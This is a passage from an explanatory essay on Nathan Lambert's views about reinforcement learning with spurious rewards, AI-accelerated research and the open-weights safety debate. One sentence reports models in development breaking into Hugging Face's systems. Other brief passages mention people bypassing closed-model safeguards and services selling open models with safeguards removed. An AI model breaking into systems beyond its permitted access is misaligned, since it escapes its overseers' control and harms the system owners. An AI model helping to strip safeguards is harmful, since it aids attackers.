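| The correct answer, training on a single problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have had another source. The researchers found that Qwen often wrote computer code to help it reason, although it could not run the code. Answers that included code were more often correct, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

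*Spurious Rewards* traced the increase to the clipping rule in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If the scores are random, the effects should cancel out over time. But clipping limits how far a token's probability can change in one round. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12. A token at 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the limit has no effect on its rise. The rule therefore restrains unlikely choices more than likely ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. *Spurious Rewards* found little or no improvement on average when clipping was removed.

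Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from the same rewards. In his newsletter, Lambert called the results a strong endorsement of the elicitation view. The paper recommended testing new methods on several model families, because Qwen can improve for reasons unrelated to the method.

Later work has weakened the result. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* argues that several popular papers, including this one, understated how well the models performed before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* puts Qwen's starting score at 64.3%, compared with 49.4% in the original paper. If the scores after training are right, the gain falls to about 6.5 points from random rewards and about 14 from correct ones, so random rewards achieve less than half as much as correct ones, rather than nearly three quarters. A prompt filled with meaningless placeholder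 text raised the model's score by 19.4%, which also suggests that the original test understated its normal performance.

The other problem is memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards on MATH-500, but on a new set of problems only correct rewards gave stable improvement. Most of the gain from random rewards also disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Alibaba had released the model.

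Memorisation may not explain all the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports such gains in models outside the Qwen family and argues that the clipping effect is too small to account for them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave strings of random tokens to OLMo 2, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded its answers at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was present, which suggests that the instruction alone can elicit useful behaviour that training then reinforces. The cause is unsettled, but the experiments show that some reported gains from RLVR come from habits the model already had or problems it had memorised. They do not rule out that correct rewards sometimes add more.

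### Does longer training add new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) ran a more direct test, letting base models and versions trained by RLVR try each problem many times. The trained models were more likely to succeed in the first few tries, but with enough tries the base models solved a wider range of problems. To check whether lucky guesses explained this, the researchers read the reasoning for 25 hard questions that a base model had answered, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In the models they tested, RLVR made the models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but lost some of the rarer ones.

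Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model could not solve no matter how many times it tried. The starting model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, so the study does not compare reinforcement learning with a raw base model, but it does show that results from short runs may not hold for longer ones.

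Lambert had moved towards this position by May 2025. He wrote that elicitation had explained most of what people saw from reinforcement learning "up until o3", and that larger runs would eventually teach models new behaviour. He cited the researcher Sholto Douglas's point that DeepMind's Go and chess programs learned to play beyond human level from reward alone, given a clean enough signal.

Lambert was slower to revise the book. In its November 2025 text, he still wrote that "all we are doing" in post-training is extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour. In the September 2026 text, he expects this elicitation view to hold only for lighter recipes, such as those that specialise an existing model, and not for the models that use the most compute. The revision is only partial, because he still claims that the base model determines the vast majority of the final model's potential.

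Lambert cites the growth in computing as evidence of the change. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning and 2.8 million to pretrain the underlying model, so reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total. Ai2 later trained Olmo 3.1 Think, a fully open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 200 GPUs. That comes to about 134,000 GPU hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for R1, although DeepSeek's project was much larger.

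These figures show that post-training is no longer a small final step, but they do not measure how much of a model's ability is new. Douglas treats the amount of computing as a reasonable proxy for the knowledge that training adds. R1 does not fit that rule well, because 5% of the computing changed what the model could do far more than 5% would suggest. A developer could also use a lot of computing to make old abilities more reliable. Tests for problems the starting model can never solve, like those in *ProRL*, are better evidence.

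### Rapid progress without a runaway

If reinforcement learning can teach models to do AI research, those models might help build better ones, which would speed up research further. In 2025 Lambert discussed this possibility in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which automated research quickly leads to superhuman AI. He expected rapid progress but no runaway self-improvement, and still held that view in October 2026.

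Lambert argued that labs make much of their progress through slow, untidy work on data, and that a model can be excellent at coding but lack the broader skills that research needs. His figures suggest that computing time is another constraint, since a single experiment on how to scale reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. An AI researcher that came up with ideas and wrote code much faster than a person would still have to wait for the results.

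Evidence from November 2026 challenges at least part of this. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The obstacles Lambert described had not prevented a large acceleration. But a runaway would require the acceleration itself to keep growing, and one doubling is not enough to tell whether it will. Developers can also write automatic checks most easily for well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

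The AI Futures Project drew a much stronger conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* the same month. Everyone who wrote it now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Lambert could accept that estimate and still reject the forecast if he thinks data work and the cost of experiments will limit the next speed-up more than they limited this one.

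## Why does Lambert defend open models, and how does he answer the safety objections?

Researchers could run the experiments with random rewards because Alibaba had published Qwen's weights. Alibaba had not released the training data, so they could only infer that the model had memorised test problems. With a fully open model such as Ai2's Olmo, they could have searched the data.

In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert distinguishes open-weights models from fully open ones, which others can reproduce and which he calls "open source." Some releases fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that analysts checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

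Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* criticises governments for treating open source as one stable category. The difference between releasing only a model's weights and also releasing its data and code matters for regulation, because misuse requires only the weights, while scientists studying why a model behaves as it does often need all three. Lambert's scientific argument is therefore strongest for fully open models, but the safety dispute is mostly about open-weights models near the frontier, whose developers usually keep their data private.

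### The case for openness

Lambert defends open models mainly because outsiders can study them. In *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, August 2026), he called them the best tool available for public understanding of frontier risks, since independent researchers cannot run large reinforcement learning experiments on a model they reach only through a company's website or programming interface. He gave a recent example in which models that OpenAI was still developing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used an open model in its defence because the closed ones restricted security work.

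Lambert and Xu (2026) go further in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, arguing that transparency makes open models safer because many engineers can find and fix their faults. They borrow this argument from software, where it works because engineers can read source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. A year earlier, Lambert had written that there would never be proof that Chinese models could not leave vulnerabilities in the code they write.

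He also wants to limit the power of a few companies. He expects the corporations to win, but thinks good open alternatives can affect how much they win by. But open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it, because training a leading model still takes a lot of money and the company that pays can stop publishing. Meta was reconsidering its open approach by mid-2025.

The argument about dependence on suppliers has better evidence. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic had reduced its best model's abilities when customers used it to improve other models. Neither step could have affected a model that a customer had already downloaded. Lambert adds that closed laboratories spend most of their resources on the next model, while open researchers can pursue ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce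 results.

### From Llama 2 to the American DeepSeek Project

In 2023, when open research was usually built on Meta's Llama models, Lambert observed in Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* that people compared open models almost entirely on helpfulness. Later that year, researchers showed how easy it was to undo a model's safety training. Lambert responded in Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* that most arguments for requiring "safety" in open releases could barely be defended anymore, and that developers should release the weights anyway.

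A critic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same research, arguing that if safeguards do not last, the only dependable control is to keep the weights private. Lambert's conclusion made sense if the models of the time could do little harm even without safeguards. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, cites a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues as showing that open text models had added very little to documented risks. This finding applies to particular models, so it needs checking again as models improve.

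In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very large models. In Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, Lambert wrote that the open-source community's campaign against the bill could be a turning point for AI regulation. Some opponents feared that developers would have to be able to shut down copies they had given away. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis, answered that this rule covered only copies still in the company's possession, and that only companies training giant models would have to run the bill's tests. The post accepted that a developer cannot recall a released model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*).

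DeepSeek's success in 2025 turned Lambert's attention to who would supply the open models. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, wrote that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek. In July he set out a remedy in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*: within two years, a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1, with the performance of the best public models of 2025. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. The project had two goals:

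- to make American or other Western technology the default basis for AI research again
- to reduce the risk that companies could build advanced products only on closed, for-profit models

He wrote that, on current trends, the chance of this happening was "diminishing, minute".

A month later he turned the proposal into a campaign called ATOM, for American Truly Open Models. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* recommends that the United States maintain at least one laboratory, and preferably several, with 10,000 or more leading processors devoted to open models. It argues that spreading the same money over many small projects would leave none with enough computing power. China already had at least five laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. Lambert worked for an open-model developer at the time and stood to benefit from such funding, but others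 can check the adoption figures behind the campaign.

| What the figures count | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 | 60 million | 10 million |
| Total downloads from leading developers, August 2025 | About 300 million | About 300 million |
| New fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, August 2025 | 15% built on Llama | Over 40% built on Qwen |

The Chinese lead then grew to more than 400 million total downloads by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 major open models. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports Hugging Face figures of over 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

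Those two counts differ too much to describe the same thing, and downloads are a poor guide to how much the most capable models are used. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters make up 83% of downloads where the size is known, and models above 100 billion only 1%. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". The direction of change is still clear, because downloads and fine-tuned models moved the same way.

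### What developers have built since

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, as Interconnects noted that week. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November with its full training data, training process and checkpoints, as Willison emphasised. The ATOM Project counted roughly 20 laboratories releasing good open models in each of the United States and China, but many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licences.

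Size was still the main difference in 2026. From January to July, the largest new Chinese open model of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, no original American open model reached 130 billion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, with 952 billion, from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adapted from Chinese ones.

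Lambert's proposal is therefore about half fulfilled, and his deadline is mid-2027. American companies have reached the scale he asked for, but with models that are not fully open. Ai2's fully open models have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the 200 to 600 billion or more that the ATOM text gave as the leading edge.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers have stayed close to the best closed models. In early 2026 Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, and that April he put the usual lag at 6 to 18 months. By August he put it at 3 to 9 months. In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

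Overall scores can overstate how capable open models are. In the October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked about fourth on one combined index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but trailed Astra by about 20 points on a science test. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in security skills. The gap has not widened as forecast on any of these measures, but it has not closed either.

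### Why critics want limits

A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, block users and correct faults after release. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) starts from the fact that developers lose this control once they publish the weights. Thinking Machines Lab publishes open-weights models, but it too concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that the misuse risks are real and release is irreversible.

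The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* applies this argument to an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It argues that nearly all the defences he proposes rely on bad actors being unable to get the weights. With open models "bad actors have access by default", so these defences fail from the start. Developers' built-in safeguards do not make up for this, because anyone with the weights can remove them. Saxe (2026), a security specialist who wants more open releases, agrees in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one.

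These objections became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers ways into "essentially all the software on Earth" and that the result "would be chaos". Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. By June, Uren (2026) thought open-weights models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

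Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position partly because a lead of about six months would give closed developers time to warn the public and prepare. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast people repair software, and some old systems may never be repaired. Defending against biological attacks would be even harder. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts with a strong presumption in favour of openness but expresses concern that attack will eventually outpace defence, since human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Lambert's replies are mostly about software, where a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find and fix flaws.

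### Lambert's replies, and how they have held up

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Lambert recalled that people had given similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He called the new case "more nuanced" because attacks on computer systems were now happening, and he accepted that they might be a red line beyond which releasing a text model became "morally grey". He thought developers of image models had already crossed such a line by enabling nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

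His first argument was that open developers would need time to match Mythos. That spring he forecast in Interconnects that no open-weights model would match it in 2026, because the Chinese laboratories he had spoken to were short of resources. But he had also noticed a weakness in this argument. He guessed that most hacking ability came from coding skill, which developers can train with public data, and he expected open models to keep up better there than in other fields.

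The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 test attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Lambert now says that it crosses the Mythos threshold by all measures. His forecast failed within about five months, so the delay gives useful time to prepare but is not a lasting barrier.

His second reply was that such models are expensive to run. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end processors, at around $10,000 a day, but he warned readers not to treat these numbers as fact. Even if they are right, the price would stop hobbyists but not a government or a successful criminal group. Attackers also don't need to run a model themselves, because companies already sell access to open models with the safeguards removed, and customers can share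 the cost of the hardware. Mozilla found that an open model scored within two points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a combined index at 30% of the price. The cost argument is getting weaker, although running the largest models privately is still expensive.

Lambert's argument against a national ban has held up better. If the United States banned open models and China did not, criminals could still download Chinese ones, but law-abiding American companies and researchers would lose access to open models. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, concludes that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that governments are not close to one. He feared an American ban within six months. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

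This argument does not show that any particular developer should release a dangerous model. Lambert also weakens his claim that nobody can stop open development by predicting that China will not encourage releases that spread serious risks. If a few laboratories and governments can withhold the most capable models, an agreement among them might achieve more than a ban by one country.

He also argues that closed models are less secure than their defenders think. Unauthorised users got into Mythos during a limited private trial, and people regularly bypass the safeguards on other closed models. But a company can shut out an intruder once it finds one, while no one can cut off access to a downloaded copy. Lambert acknowledges this when he calls open release a "one-way door".

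Thinking Machines Lab proposes something between a ban and immediate release. It would test each model, study whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, and release models in stages while defenders prepare. Lambert recommends the lab's essay as a clear account of how to balance openness and safety. In April he had already suggested studying how to monitor, and if necessary regulate, specific dangerous abilities, which is compatible with his opposition to a general ban.

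### The October 2026 reassessment

On 6 October, in the Interconnects post *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken*, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He argued that security incidents would have increased faster, but that the level of risk would not have changed suddenly. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of serious harm.

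A wave of critical software vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed within weeks, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He conceded that he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to the safety researchers who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He now considered an expensive, forced change in how people work with software inevitable, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for it. He added that he was not a security expert and was "nervous" about his position.

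Lambert still "largely" stood by the original post. He thought some prominent warnings had been exaggerated, citing the podcast host Rob Wiblin's phrase "an actual disaster", and he found Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable. Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far affected only those running large digital products. He stressed that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm, and that people are good at muddling through and fixing urgent problems. He said his real view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders.

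In his 6 October post, Lambert wrote that his opponents had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weights models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm of a kind not seen before. This is the clearest test of his position, because such harm would count against him. On 30 October he made a similar distinction between technology companies having to work extra hard on security and public infrastructure "actually going down".

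This test may be slow to reveal a problem. When an attacker runs a downloaded model privately, the developer has no record of it, and investigators may never learn which model was used. A month without publicly attributed attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. The October vulnerabilities are also ambiguous, because a count of newly disclosed flaws doesn't show whether people found them with open or closed models, and software becomes safer when defenders find and fix flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) had found a similar uncertainty in June: Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.
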